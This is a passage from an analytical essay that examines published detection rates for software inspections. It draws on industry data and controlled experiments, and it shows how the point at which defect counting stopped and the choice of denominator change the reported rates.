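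Laurent Bossavit, a former programmer who heads Institut Agile in France, helped Bolton with his investigation. He has written a book on software engineering claims that change as people repeat them. When another member of a system safety mailing list offered data as evidence, Derek Jones (2018), in *Another question*, linked to his post again and recommended scepticism. Several readers of Bolton's posts proposed explanations for the oddities, but the comments include no reply from Capers Jones.

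In his late 2012 article, Jones complains that companies selling static analysis tools publish no accurate figures on how well the tools work, and says they should report the ranges of their results every year. He also criticises the industry for adopting pair programming, in which two people write code together, on little or no empirical evidence. To meet the same standard, his own table of inspection rates would need to give at least the number of projects in each row, the years they cover and the rule for assigning defects to a step.

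### What the tables are still good for

Any organisation can use the measure without Jones's data, by counting the defects it removes and those its customers report. It can then compare one release with the next, as long as it keeps the same cut-off and the number of users doesn't change much. Jones did more than most to persuade managers to do this.

Jones's ranking of methods has also been fairly steady. Formal inspections rank above most kinds of testing in each version, and in the 2011 table they beat informal reviews by about 35 points. The ranking deserves some weight as the judgement of a consultant who visited hundreds of companies, but it isn't independent evidence for the exact size of the gap. When the same numbers appear in *Code Complete*, on a blog and in a consultant's slides, they often all come from Jones.

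Planners can use the figures as assumptions, provided they vary them. A planning model on AgileConnection, a website for software practitioners, starts from Jones's 5.00 defects per function point, then repeats the calculation with 4 and 3 to represent more disciplined teams. The same approach works for inspection rates, where the choice of value makes a large difference. Of 100 defects in the code, an inspection would leave 15 at Jones's 2011 average, 40 at the handbook's typical rate and 55 at its lowest rate. Sixty percent is the typical rate for a code inspection in *Code Complete* and the minimum in Jones's later table, so planners without their own data have more reason to start at 60 percent than at 85.

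## Company projects that counted defects through testing and release

Jones gives no project counts for his inspection rates, but other authors have published rates for named companies, some of them for a single project. Briand and colleagues summarise most of these rates in their benchmark study. Apart from Fagan's projects, they say when defect counting stopped in only two cases, at Bull HN and Cardiac Pacemakers. For the rest, the evidence of when it stopped is indirect or missing.

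### A real-time system of 700,000 lines

The largest project with a published size was a real-time system, meaning software that must respond to events within a set time. More than 400 developers wrote its 700,000 lines and recorded quality data over several years of design, coding and testing. Collofello and Woodfield (1989) described the project in *Evaluating the effectiveness of reliability-assurance techniques*. According to Briand and colleagues, the paper reports detection rates of 54 percent for design inspections, 64 percent for code inspections and 38 percent for testing.

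If half of the defects arose in design and half in coding, and each inspection found its usual share of the defects that reached it, the two inspections together would find about 74 percent. Of 100 design defects, the design inspection would leave 46, and the code inspection would leave 17 of those. Of 100 coding defects, the code inspection would leave 36. The combined rate lies between Fagan's two thirds for IBM systems programming and his 82 percent for Aetna. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because defects that escape one inspection tend to be harder to find in the next.

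If the developers had stopped counting defects at the end of testing, the testing rate would be 100 percent. The rate of 38 percent therefore suggests that they kept counting, and that more defects turned up after testing than during it. They did know of defects from the field, since a survey asked them how long one took to correct. But 38 percent could instead be the average for a single stage of testing (unit, integration or acceptance). Three stages at that rate would together find about 76 percent.

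If the count did continue into use, the project shows how much stopping the count early can overstate the share of defects an inspection finds. Of 100 coding defects, the code inspection found 64 and testing found about 14 of the other 36. If the count had stopped after testing, the inspection's share would have been 82 percent (64 of about 78) instead of 64 percent.

### Bull HN and the end of system test

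Weller (1993), in *Lessons from three years of inspection data*, describes how the computer manufacturer Bull HN Information Systems made inspections a standard step in developing an operating system. In one project, its programmers replaced inefficient C code for a control microprocessor with Forth code. Briand and colleagues report that code inspection had found around 70 percent of the defects known at the end of system test, before any customer used the code.

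The better the tests were, the less 70 percent overstates the true rate. Suppose inspectors found 70 of 100 known defects and testers found the other 30. If the testers caught 38 percent of the defects that reached them, as in Collofello and Woodfield's project, about 49 defects remained in the code and the inspectors had found 47 percent of all the defects. If the testers caught 86 percent, as in Jones's example of four kinds of testing in a row, about 5 remained and the inspectors had found 67 percent.

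The project may also have been very small. Elsewhere Briand and colleagues describe a Bull HN team that converted 1,200 lines of C for several timing-critical routines, this time into Fortran. The descriptions are so similar that they probably refer to the same project, with one of the languages misnamed. The team first tested the new code and spent six hours on each failure. In a pilot project, inspections had taken 1.43 hours per defect, so the team stopped testing and inspected the code instead, which took less than an hour per defect.

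In a later paper, Weller suggests a starting assumption of 30 coding defects per thousand lines, or about 36 in 1,200 lines. Finding 25 of 36 is a rate of 69 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 82 percent. Testing would also have removed some defects before the inspectors began, so the 70 percent may not apply to freshly written code.

### Rates calculated from an estimated total

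In the later *Defect Management in Development and Test*, Weller (1999) gives a second figure of 70 percent from Bull HN, but this one is based on an estimated total of defects. Weller wanted to know how many defects were left before testing began, so he could not use the testers' count. Instead, he multiplied the size of the program by the number of defects he expected per thousand lines. His starting values are 1 defect from requirements, 3 from analysis, 6 from high-level design, 20 from low-level design and 30 from coding. He warns that organisations have reported anything from 4 to 200 defects per thousand lines.

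For one project, Weller expected inspections to find 60 percent of the estimated total defects, and they appeared to have found 70 percent. He considered three explanations: the team had inspected better than usual, the programmers had made fewer mistakes, or the program was bigger than planned. A count of the finished code showed that the program was 13 percent bigger than planned. Raising the estimated total by 13 percent lowers the rate to 62 percent, close to what he had expected. Weller altered the data in his examples, though he calls the examples representative of real projects.

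Another of Weller's examples shows the risk in this method. A product of 20,000 lines with an expected 50 defects per thousand lines should contain 1,000 defects. The inspections found 500, or 50 percent, where he had expected 60 percent. Weller plots preparation speed for every meeting to catch bad inspections, and in one outlying meeting he discovered that one of the three inspectors hadn't prepared at all. But if the inspectors had prepared at a normal speed, he would keep the expected 60 percent and lower the estimated total to 833 defects. That is a sensible way to plan testing, as long as nobody later quotes the assumed 60 percent as a finding.

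In *Experience in Software Inspection Techniques*, Brunskill and Samuel compared inspection with testing on programs of about 300 lines at Staffordshire University. They assumed that inspection was 60 percent effective for both the C and the Fortran program because that rate was "historically acceptable", and calculated the rates for testing, 35 and 30 percent, from it. Their tables list the 60 percent with the results, with a note underneath giving the assumption.

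### ICL

At the British computer company ICL, inspections found 57.7 percent of defects and took 6 percent of the total development effort, according to Briand and colleagues, who cite Kitchenham and others. The rate covers ICL's software inspections as a whole, so the comparable figures are Fagan's combined rates and the 74 percent calculated for Collofello and Woodfield's project, which are both higher.

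The ICL figure could come from a small number of defects, even though its decimal place makes it look more exact than the others. Fifteen defects out of 26 would give 57.7 percent. Briand and colleagues don't report the size of the software or when ICL stopped counting defects. If ICL stopped before release, the true rate was lower.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

NASA's contractors counted defects in the Space Shuttle's flight software for much longer than most companies could. The software had 450,000 lines of core code, and NASA released 22 versions of it between 1981 and 1999. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that, by IBM's own measures, the internal checks on the main system, which IBM wrote, found about 80 percent of known errors before IBM built each new version and 98 percent before it first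 released the version.

IBM's 80 percent covers all its checks of the software before a build, including design and code inspections. Inspections probably account for most of it, since programmers can test only separate modules before a build.

A similar figure for later versions is even less suitable as an inspection rate. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) covers ten versions of the software. The developer of the main system found 886 defects more than about 400 days before release and 209 after that point. The early defects make up 81 percent of the total, and between 71 and 92 percent for individual versions. Zelkowitz and Rus write that the developer tracks defects once a module becomes part of a build, so the count may leave out everything inspectors found before then.

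The number of defects supports that reading. Zelkowitz and Rus report 403,600 lines of new and modified code for nine of the ten versions. The developer recorded 1,025 defects in those nine, or about 2.5 per thousand lines. Weller's range for other organisations starts at 4 per thousand. The Shuttle's programmers were unusually careful, but a count this low probably leaves out many of their defects. If IBM's 80 percent still held, and the 1,025 were the remaining fifth, the programmers would have made about 13 defects per thousand lines, which is easier to believe.

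The National Research Council's committee also looked at which errors the inspections were likely to miss. Inspectors compared two descriptions of the same module, such as its requirements and its design, but did not usually ask whether the requirements suited the hardware. They gave little attention to abnormal situations such as a crew error or a failed component. Herbert Hecht's earlier study for NASA found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems that emerged in late testing.

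What inspectors are asked to find also affects the reported rate, because a developer may not count other errors. In 1992 the shuttle Endeavour's software failed to give the crew a result they needed during a rendezvous with an Intelsat satellite, because it mixed numbers stored at different precisions. A senior member of IBM's technical staff said the software had been "properly coded", since it met its requirements. The fault caused a malfunction, so it was still an escaped defect, but a developer who counts only departures from the requirements would leave it out and report a higher rate. The committee's 98 percent comes from IBM, so it may be too high for the same reason.

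United Space Alliance (2001), by then the contractor responsible for the software, reported that nobody had discovered a critical error in the main system during 20 years of flights. That record resulted from the whole process, including the tests and an independent contractor's reviews after IBM's own checks, so it doesn't establish that a single inspection found an unusual share of the defects.

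### Two rates from Hewlett-Packard

Hewlett-Packard's published rates differ by a factor of more than three. In one division, inspections focused on code typically found 60 to 70 percent of defects, according to Briand and colleagues' summary of a report by Grady and van Slack. Franz and Shih's figures for another Hewlett-Packard project, a COBOL system for tracking sales and stock, indicate that code inspection was 19 percent effective, but that rate covers only "defects that could also be found during testing".

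This restriction removes defects from both parts of the formula. Suppose inspectors find 60 defects in a program. Nineteen would have made a test fail, and the other 41 are problems such as a misleading comment, code that can never run, or a departure from the company's coding standard. The testers then find another 81.

| What the analyst counts | Found by inspection | Found by testing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
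| All defects | 60 | 81 | 43% |
| Only defects that testing could find | 19 | 81 | 19% |

Both rates are correct for the same inspection. The lower rate is better for deciding how much testing an inspection replaces, because removing a misleading comment saves the testers no work. The higher rate includes faults that could cost money later, when another programmer trusts the comment.

The restriction can't easily explain the whole gap between the two projects. Counting all defects would raise the rate from 19 to 65 percent only if the inspectors found about 131 defects that no test could reveal for every 19 that a test could, or about seven of every eight defects they found. The COBOL team's inspections were therefore probably weaker at finding faults that affect how the program runs, or the two projects counted different things as defects.

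Grady also published averages of 55 percent for design inspections and 60 percent for code inspections. *Code Complete* gives the same two numbers as typical rates. Its table comes partly from Jones, so one source may repeat another, and the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Kelly, Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, analysed 203 inspections on five projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's uncrewed planetary missions. The inspections took place between February 1987 and April 1990, and nearly all participants had taken a course in formal inspections. The analysis left out eleven other reports because the teams had broken basic rules of the method. Only 34 of the 203 inspections covered code, and the rest covered requirements, designs and test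 documents.

The average inspection involved 5.2 people, took 27.7 hours of staff time and covered 35.4 pages. It found 4.2 major defects, which would make the system fail or keep it from meeting a requirement, and 13.0 minor ones. The inspectors corrected spelling and grammar mistakes but did not count them. In total, the 203 inspections found about 850 major defects.

JPL can't calculate a detection rate from these records, because Kelly and colleagues didn't count the defects that testers and users found later. The 850 major defects are consistent with very different results:

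| Assumed detection rate | Major defects found | Major defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 850 | 1,275 |
| 60% | 850 | 567 |
| 80% | 850 | 213 |

The records measure the time to find a defect well, because it doesn't depend on how many defects were missed. JPL's teams took 1.1 hours to find a defect and half an hour to fix it. ICL spent 1.58 hours on each defect in its design inspections, Bull HN 1.43 in its pilot project, and Hewlett-Packard's COBOL team about 1. The companies' times per defect vary far less than their detection rates. Collofello and Woodfield's estimates of 6.3 to 7.5 hours are much higher, but they include the time to correct the defect and come from a survey of developers.

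The number of defects found per page is harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues fitted a curve that falls from about 1.7 defects per page for requirements to about 0.3 for code. The code may have had fewer defects per page, or the inspectors may have missed more of them. Kelly and colleagues also found fewer defects per page in inspections that covered more pages. Those teams probably read faster and missed a larger share of the defects, but teams may also have scheduled more pages when the material was simple and had fewer defects to find.

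Kelly and colleagues recommend larger teams for requirements and high-level designs because larger teams found more defects per page. But teams of seven or eight mostly inspected requirements, which had the most defects per page of any document type. Teams of three to six mostly inspected detailed designs, so the effect of team size can't be separated from the effect of document type.

JPL's code inspections found about three times as many defects per page as its code audits, in which a single reviewer read the code. If the code in both groups was equally faulty, the single reviewers found at most about a third of the defects, even if the inspections found all of them. The audits covered only new code, while much of the inspected code was reused and had probably lost some of its defects already, which would make the single reviewers' rate lower still. The JPL data contain no other information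 about missed defects, so they don't set a similar limit for inspections.

JPL's mix of defects may also explain part of the gap between the two Hewlett-Packard rates. About three quarters of JPL's defects were minor, and problems of clarity were among the most common kinds. If the COBOL team's inspectors found the same mix, and testing could have revealed only the major defects, the team's rate of 19 percent would rise to about 49 percent with all defects counted, still below the other division's 60 to 70 percent.

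JPL would have needed testing results for the same documents to calculate a detection rate. Bell Labs had such results for code. According to the abstract of *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), its model combines data from several hundred code inspections with later testing results, and relates inspection effort per thousand lines to effectiveness. Bell Labs used the model to set guidelines for preparation and reading speed.

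### Rates and stopping points compared

Briand and colleagues also summarise rates from three other companies. AT&T Bell Laboratories achieved a rate of more than 70 percent in code inspections. IBM's laboratory in Rochester published separate rates for source code, pseudocode (a design written in a form close to code), and specifications of modules and their interfaces. Cardiac Pacemakers, which makes life-critical medical devices, reported that inspections removed 70 to 90 percent of the faults it detected during development.

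| Company or project | What the rate covers | Rate | When counting stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collofello and Woodfield's project | Design inspections | 54% | Probably after testing |
| Collofello and Woodfield's project | Code inspections | 64% | Probably after testing |
| Bull HN | Code inspection | About 70% | End of system test |
| ICL | Software inspections together | 57.7% | Not given |
| Space Shuttle, IBM | All checks before a build | About 80% | After release |
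| Hewlett-Packard, one division | Inspections, mainly of code | 60–70% | Not given |
| Hewlett-Packard, COBOL system | Code inspection, only defects that testing could find | 19% | Not given |
| AT&T Bell Laboratories | Code inspections | Over 70% | Not given |
| IBM Rochester | Source code inspections | 60% | Not given |
| IBM Rochester | Pseudocode inspections | 80% | Not given |
| IBM Rochester | Module and interface specifications | 88% | Not given |
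| Cardiac Pacemakers | Inspections together | 70–90% | End of development |

Bull HN and Cardiac Pacemakers both stopped counting defects before customers used the software, and both have high rates. Collofello and Woodfield's code inspections would also have had a rate above 80 percent if counting had stopped earlier. The two rates at the top of the table are therefore better starting points for estimating a single inspection's rate than most of the higher ones below them, even though the date when counting stopped is inferred.

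Briand and colleagues used the published data to estimate a minimum, most likely and maximum rate for each kind of inspection. The rates are 25, 57 and 84 percent for design inspections and 19, 57 and 70 percent for code inspections. The design minimum is a figure from Jones for informal design reviews, so it doesn't describe formal inspections. The design maximum is the average of IBM Rochester's two rates for design documents. The code minimum is Franz and Shih's restricted rate, and the code maximum is the rate from Bull HN, whose defect count stopped at the end of system test.

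Excluding the two minimums, the rates for a single formal inspection in the table range from 54 to 88 percent, and all of them come from companies that chose to publish them.

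## Experiments in which the number of defects was known in advance

Nobody has a complete count of the defects in a company project, but experimenters come closer to one by using short programs whose defects they planted or already know.

### What a known total repairs and what it distorts

An experimenter not only sets the number of defects in advance but can also have many people review the same item, which few companies would pay for. The results show how much reviewers differ on identical work. Random assignment keeps the most capable people from all using the same method.

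Participants can't usefully review the same program twice, because they would remember the defects from the first time. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) compares four experiments on reading and testing and describes the usual solution. Each participant uses every method, but on a different program each time, and the experimenter varies who uses which method on which program. Biffl and colleagues later used planted defects to study second inspections.

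The programs have to be short enough to review in a few hours. Those in the four experiments range from 63 statements to 365 lines, so none has the defects that lie in the connections between parts of a large system, which probably raises the detection rate. But the participants don't know the program and can't question its author, which probably lowers it.

Experimenters can count defects most cleanly when each one causes a visible failure and none hides another, which isn't always true of real defects. Lott and Rombach warn that people may find nothing if there are too few defects and may become disgusted with the task if there are too many. Participants know that the program contains defects, so they may look harder than they would at work.

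### Myers's 59 professionals

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced data processing professionals taking a course for IBM employees a PL/I program that arranged text into lines. The program had 63 statements and 15 known defects, or 238 defects per thousand statements. This is above the top of Weller's range for whole organisations, 200 per thousand lines.

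Sixteen people tested the program using only its specification, and another 16 also had the source code. The other 27 formed nine teams of three and reviewed the code by hand. Team members prepared separately and then met for up to 90 minutes, while the testers could continue until they believed they had found all the defects.

The review teams found on average 5.7 of the 15 defects, or about 38 percent. Lott and Rombach report an average of about one third for the whole experiment, so the testers did slightly worse than the reviewers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Review took the most time per defect, and testing with the source code took the least.

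Myers called the variability among individuals "tremendous". Burke describes an experiment with 15 known bugs, almost certainly this one, in which people found 5 on average and nobody found more than 9. Many testers overlooked failures visible in their own output, and they mostly tried ordinary inputs.

The comparison between methods is weak because Myers didn't assign people at random. He tried to balance the groups, but too few participants knew both PL/I and reviewing. The review teams may have had an advantage because they knew PL/I best, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 1.5 and 2.1 for the two groups of testers. With only nine teams, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the methods.

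The reviews were less strict than formal inspections, and Lott and Rombach call the method "ad hoc". The 38 percent therefore applies to small, informally organised teams.

The total of 15 is itself open to dispute. When Basili and Selby later reused the program in their own experiment, they left out some of the more controversial defects and kept nine. In the most favourable case, where everything that Myers's teams found was among those nine, the teams' rate would have been 63 percent. A planted or recorded total therefore depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a defect.

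The best method in the experiment, in both defects found and cost, was to have two people test the program independently and then pool their results. If two people each find a third of the defects, and their misses are independent, together they would find 56 percent. The pairs in the experiment probably found less, because people tend to overlook some of the same defects.

### Basili and Selby's single readers

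Victor Basili and Richard Selby of the University of Maryland ran a larger and better controlled experiment with 74 people in three groups (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). Two groups were students, and the third were professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation.

Everyone reviewed or tested three programs, using a different method on each:

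- **Code reading.** The reader worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these descriptions into a specification of the whole, and compared it with the official one.
- **Functional testing.** The tester chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code.
- **Structural testing.** The tester chose inputs from the code so that every statement ran at least once, and only then received the specification.

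Each reader worked alone, without a moderator or a meeting. This is closest to individual preparation in a formal inspection, though Lott and Rombach think this way of reading may be considerably more rigorous than an ordinary code inspection. The results are therefore detection rates for one trained reader, not for formal inspections.

The experiment used four programs with 34 defects in all. Two programs contained only defects from their original development, and the other two had both original and planted defects. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, or about 80 lines an hour. That pace is slow enough that a shortage of time probably doesn't explain the defects they missed.

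Basili and Selby give each group's mean rate for the three methods together. For reading alone they give the number of defects found, and dividing this by the average number in the group's programs gives an approximate rate:

| Group | People | All methods, mean rate (standard deviation) | Found by reading, per program | Present, per program | Reading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1982 | 29 | 55% (26) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 56% |
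| Students, 1983 | 13 | 40% (27) | 3.0 | 9.0 | 33% |
| Professionals, 1984 | 32 | 50% (27) | 5.1 | 9.3 | 55% |

The share of defects the professionals found by reading depends on how one averages. Basili and Selby estimate that reading found 16 percentage points more of the defects than the two testing methods did on average, which implies about 60 percent for reading and 44 for testing. Their estimate averages each person's percentage, so a program with 7 defects counts as much as one with 12. The table's 55 percent weights every defect equally.

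Across all three groups, readers found an average of 54 percent of the defects, with a standard deviation of 29 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of readers would have scored below 25 percent or above 83. In each group, at least one person found no defects with one of the methods, and at least one person found them all.

Years of professional experience explain little of this spread. Their correlation with the number of defects found was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The choice of program mattered much more. With the three methods taken together, the professionals found these shares:

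| Program | Lines | Defects present | Found, on average | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-handling routines | 147 | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

Size is an obvious explanation, but the list-handling program's defects were also easier to find. Four of the seven look like versions of one mistake about where a list ends, so anyone who noticed one was likely to notice the others. Three programs are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of related defects.

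The code had no comments, which made it harder to read. Basili and Selby call this a worst case for readers and expect that helpful comments would have improved the results.

The professionals also overestimated their success, believing they had found 75 percent of the defects when the actual average was 50 percent. The readers' estimates correlated more strongly with their results (0.79) than the testers' did, so readers could tell a good session from a bad one. But the correlation doesn't show that their estimates were right on average. Someone who finds 5 defects and believes this is 75 percent of the total expects fewer than 2 more, when at the actual average of 50 percent, 5 would remain.

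Other experiments gave mixed results on whether reading works better than testing. In a 1976 study by Hetzel, 39 students and professionals found fewer defects by reading than by either of two kinds of testing. Kamsties and Lott repeated Basili and Selby's design with 50 students in two groups and found no significant difference in the share of failures that each method exposed. Their participants found about half of the known defects on average. Across these experiments, the overall share of defects found, about half, is more consistent than the ranking of the methods.

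### Kinds of defect that readers missed

Basili and Selby sorted the 34 defects into six kinds. Wagner uses their rates to judge how hard each kind is to find by the share that people missed. The table gives that share for readers and for functional testers, with an example of each kind from the programs.

| Kind | Example | Number | Missed by readers | Missed by functional testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
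| Computation | The plotting program labels its axes wrongly | 8 | 29% | 36% |
| Initialisation | The line length starts at 31 characters, not 30 | 2 | 35% | 25% |
| Interface | A routine reports a list as one item too short | 13 | 53% | 69% |
| Control | A stray blank appears before the first word | 7 | 57% | 33% |
| Data | A word used twice in a title gets two index entries | 3 | 79% | 72% |
| Cosmetic | An error message reads "word to long" | 1 | 83% | 92% |

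The two highest rates come from too few defects to show how often reviewers miss such defects in general. The data rate comes from three defects, and the cosmetic rate comes from that one spelling mistake, which apparently 4 of 24 readers reported. Most of the testers who ran the program had the misspelled message in their output and didn't report it either, perhaps because they didn't think it worth mentioning.

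The rates for interface, computation and control defects have better support. Readers found significantly more interface defects than either group of testers, and Basili and Selby suggest that combining the descriptions of separate routines is a good way to expose them. Functional testers found significantly more control defects than readers, so the two methods partly complement each other.

Reading also worked about as well for missing code as for wrong code. Readers found 56 percent of the omissions and 54 percent of the other defects. Structural testers found only 39 percent of the omissions, and 44 percent of those testers found none. This fits Fagan's finding that most of the logic errors his inspectors caught were omissions.

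Because some kinds of defect are harder to find than others, adding readers helps less than it would if all defects were equally hard to find. The detection rates, weighted by the number of defects of each kind, imply that one reader would miss about 50.5% of the 34 defects. Three readers working independently would miss about 4.4 defects (34 × 0.505³) if all were equally hard to find, but about 5.6 when each kind has its own rate. More than a third of those 5.6 would be data and cosmetic defects, which make up only 4 of the 34.

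Shared misses, which are defects that several reviewers all tend to overlook, are probably more common than this calculation suggests, because defects of the same kind also differ in how hard they are to find.

### An experiment with Fagan's inspection steps

*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues, 1995) describes a test of Fagan's inspection method on four Pascal programs, each with four known defects. The programs were 573 to 906 lines long and had been written to the same specification for an earlier experiment. Three teams inspected all four programs, following Fagan's steps from planning to the meeting, with a checklist and a separate moderator and reader.

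So and colleagues used a reduced form of formal inspection. Each team had only two people, who also served as the inspectors, because too few volunteers could be recruited. The programs' authors were not available, and the teams skipped rework and follow-up, which wouldn't have changed the number of defects found. None of the six participants had used the method before, and their introduction to it and the programs took one to three hours.

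| Team | Members | Found, of 16 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A first-year graduate student and an engineer with seven years' experience | 7 | 44% |
| B | Two engineers with four years' experience each | 2 | 13% |
| C | Two graduate students, one with three years in industry | 13 | 81% |
| All three | | 22 of 48 | 46% |

The best and worst teams inspected the same code for the same defects. So and colleagues found no significant relationship between the hours a team spent and the number of defects it found, and they concluded that the team's ability mattered most. That is plausible, but three teams are too few to establish it. A fourth team would have lowered the average to 38 percent if it had performed like B, or raised it to 55 percent if it had performed like C.

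The programs were also harder to inspect than freshly compiled code. Each had already passed more than 1.1 million random tests, and their average reliability was over 99.99 percent. Testing and earlier correction had presumably removed the obvious defects, so an inspection held before any testing may catch more than 46 percent.

One team found a defect that wasn't on the list, a wrong variable in a formula for the slope of a line. All the random tests and three earlier readers had missed it. The total was therefore at least 17, not 16, although counting the extra defect would lower the average rate only from 46 to 45 percent. The teams also reported three defects that didn't exist.

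In this experiment, adding teams gained little. The three teams together found 14 different defects, only one more than team C found alone.

The earlier experiment on the same programs allows a rough comparison with single readers. Three graduate students had read each program informally and alone before adding checks to it. Together they found 7 defects in the four programs, half as many as the inspection teams. But each program had six inspectors and only three readers, and finding defects was not the readers' main task.

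### Rates for one reader and for a team

These experiments suggest that one trained person reading a short program carefully finds about 50 percent of its defects on average. Group averages ranged from 33 to 60 percent, and the lowest came from only 13 students. An informal reader probably finds fewer. On the Korean programs, three informal readers together found 7 of the 17 defects now known, so each found at most 41 percent on average. Individuals can do far better or worse, and a manager can't predict which from their years of experience.

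Small teams found an average of 38 percent of the defects in Myers's experiment and 46 percent in So and colleagues', where the three Korean teams ranged from 13 to 81 percent. These figures come from only 12 teams, none of which had the program's author present. About 40 to 50 percent is a reasonable estimate for an inexperienced team reviewing code it has never seen. The experiments don't give a rate for a formal inspection with a trained moderator and a full team.

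The teams' averages are no higher than those of Basili and Selby's single readers, but this doesn't mean that meetings are useless. The programs and defects were different, and Basili and Selby's readers used a more demanding technique. Teams did better in the only comparison on the same programs, though that comparison was flawed.

Both team averages are below the 64 percent that Collofello and Woodfield reported for code inspections in industry. Colleagues who know the system may do better than strangers. Undiscovered defects could also explain the gap. If a company's inspectors found 64 of 100 known defects, but the code contained another 39 that nobody found, their true rate would be 46 percent.

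## Second inspections and estimates of what the first one missed

A company can learn something about what an inspection missed without planting defects or waiting for a test to fail. It can have people inspect the same item again, or apply capture-recapture to the defect lists of reviewers who worked separately.

### Second teams at AT&T

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tried second inspection teams on a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. AT&T's Bell Laboratories, later part of Lucent Technologies, was building it for its own developers of a telephone switching system. One release of that system could require about 1,500 inspections with four, five or more participants each, so the company had good reason to ask whether fewer people would be enough.

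The experiment covered 88 code inspections over 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned each unit of code, which averaged about 300 lines, to one or two teams made up of the author and one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, they also randomly chose whether the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started. They drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers and never put the same reviewer on both teams. They did not use the combination of two teams with four reviewers each because of the cost.

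The researchers compared the arrangements by the number of defects found per thousand lines:

| Arrangement | Inspections | Defects found, compared with one team of two |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | Fewer |
| One team of two | 26 | |
| One team of four | 13 | No significant difference |
| Two reviewers working separately | 23 | No significant difference |
| Two teams of two | 19 | No significant difference |

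A second team measurably increased the number of defects found only when the first team was a single reviewer. Even then, two reviewers working separately found no more defects than two reviewers on one team.

Repairs between the two inspections didn't help teams find more defects either. Among inspections from the same period, they found about as many with repairs as without. With two-person teams, the repairs raised the median wait for the meetings to end from 10 to 20 working days. Authors also complained that they were doing twice as much work, and the project dropped these arrangements after nine inspections.

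These results are hard to reconcile with another finding from the same experiment, that two teams inspecting the same unit found almost entirely different defects. If each had done as well as a single two-person team usually did, together they should have found nearly twice as many defects as one team. Perhaps reviewers looked less hard when they knew another team would read the code, but the experiment may also have been too noisy to detect the gain.

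The AT&T results were noisy. The median inspection found 18 defects per thousand lines in the first three months and 10 after that. In a follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) reported a lot of variance that the arrangements didn't explain. Before the experiment, the researchers had calculated from simulations that five inspections per arrangement could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. But they had simulated every team with the same arrangement as having the same detection rate, and real teams differ a lot, as the Korean teams did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a second team adds nothing.

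### Why the AT&T experiment gives no detection rate

Porter and colleagues didn't know how many defects the code contained, so they could not calculate what share each team found. They could still compare inspection arrangements by the number of defects found per thousand lines, because they assigned code to the arrangements at random.

They considered following the code through testing and use, but that would have taken until long after the project ended, and they expected trouble telling original mistakes from those that came with later customer requests. They also tried capture-recapture but gave it up because reviewers often found no defects in common.

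The comparisons count only true defects, which made up 18 percent of the issues that teams recorded at meetings. Another 60 percent concerned readability or coding style, and the remaining 22 percent led to no change. Counting every recorded issue would have made the number of finds more than five times as large.

The lack of overlap suggests that each reviewer found a small share of the defects. The overall median was 12 defects per thousand lines, or about four in a 300-line unit. Suppose a unit contained five defects and each of four reviewers had a one-in-four chance of finding each one. At least two reviewers would find the same defect in 78 percent of such units. The median overlap in the actual four-person teams was zero, so each reviewer probably found less than a quarter of the defects before the meeting. This estimate assumes that any reviewer could have noticed any defect. If each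 reviewer concentrated on the parts they knew best, they could have found more without overlapping. Basili and Selby's readers found about half the defects, but in shorter programs.

A lack of overlap between two reviewers is much less informative. With the same five defects and one-in-four chance of finding each, they would find no defect in common in 72 percent of units.

### Two inspections of one requirements document

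Controlled studies from Vienna give clearer evidence of what a second inspection adds, because the experimenters knew the total number of defects. In *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle*, Biffl, Halling and Kohle (2000) had 31 teams inspect a requirements document again after the defects found in the first inspection had been removed. According to Wagner, the teams found 45.2 percent of the defects in the first inspection and 36.5 percent in the second, with standard deviations of about 16 points. For a later paper by Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger (2001), he reports that the first inspection found 46 percent of all defects and the second found 21 percent.

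Wagner doesn't make clear whether the figure for the second inspection is a share of all defects or only of those that remained. The choice makes a large difference to the combined rate:

| Published figures | Combined, if the second is a share of all defects | Combined, if the second is a share of those remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 45.2%, then 36.5% | 82% | 65% |
| 46%, then 21% | 67% | 57% |

The two papers most likely use different denominators for the same experiment. Both describe 31 teams that inspected a requirements document twice. If 36.5 percent is a share of the defects that remained after the first inspection, it equals 20 percent of all defects (0.365 × 54.8 percent), close to the later paper's 21 percent. The two inspections together then found about 65 to 67 percent of all defects. If 36.5 percent were a share of all defects, the teams would have found two thirds of the remaining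 defects in the second inspection after finding fewer than half of all defects in the first. That is unlikely, because the teams had already found the easier defects.

The teams did somewhat worse the second time. If they had again found 45.2 percent of the defects still in the document, the two inspections together would have missed 30 percent. They missed about 35 percent, probably because the remaining defects were harder to see. The same teams did both inspections in the 2001 study, so they may have repeated their own oversights, but they also had the advantage of knowing the text. We can't tell from the data whether new readers would have done better.

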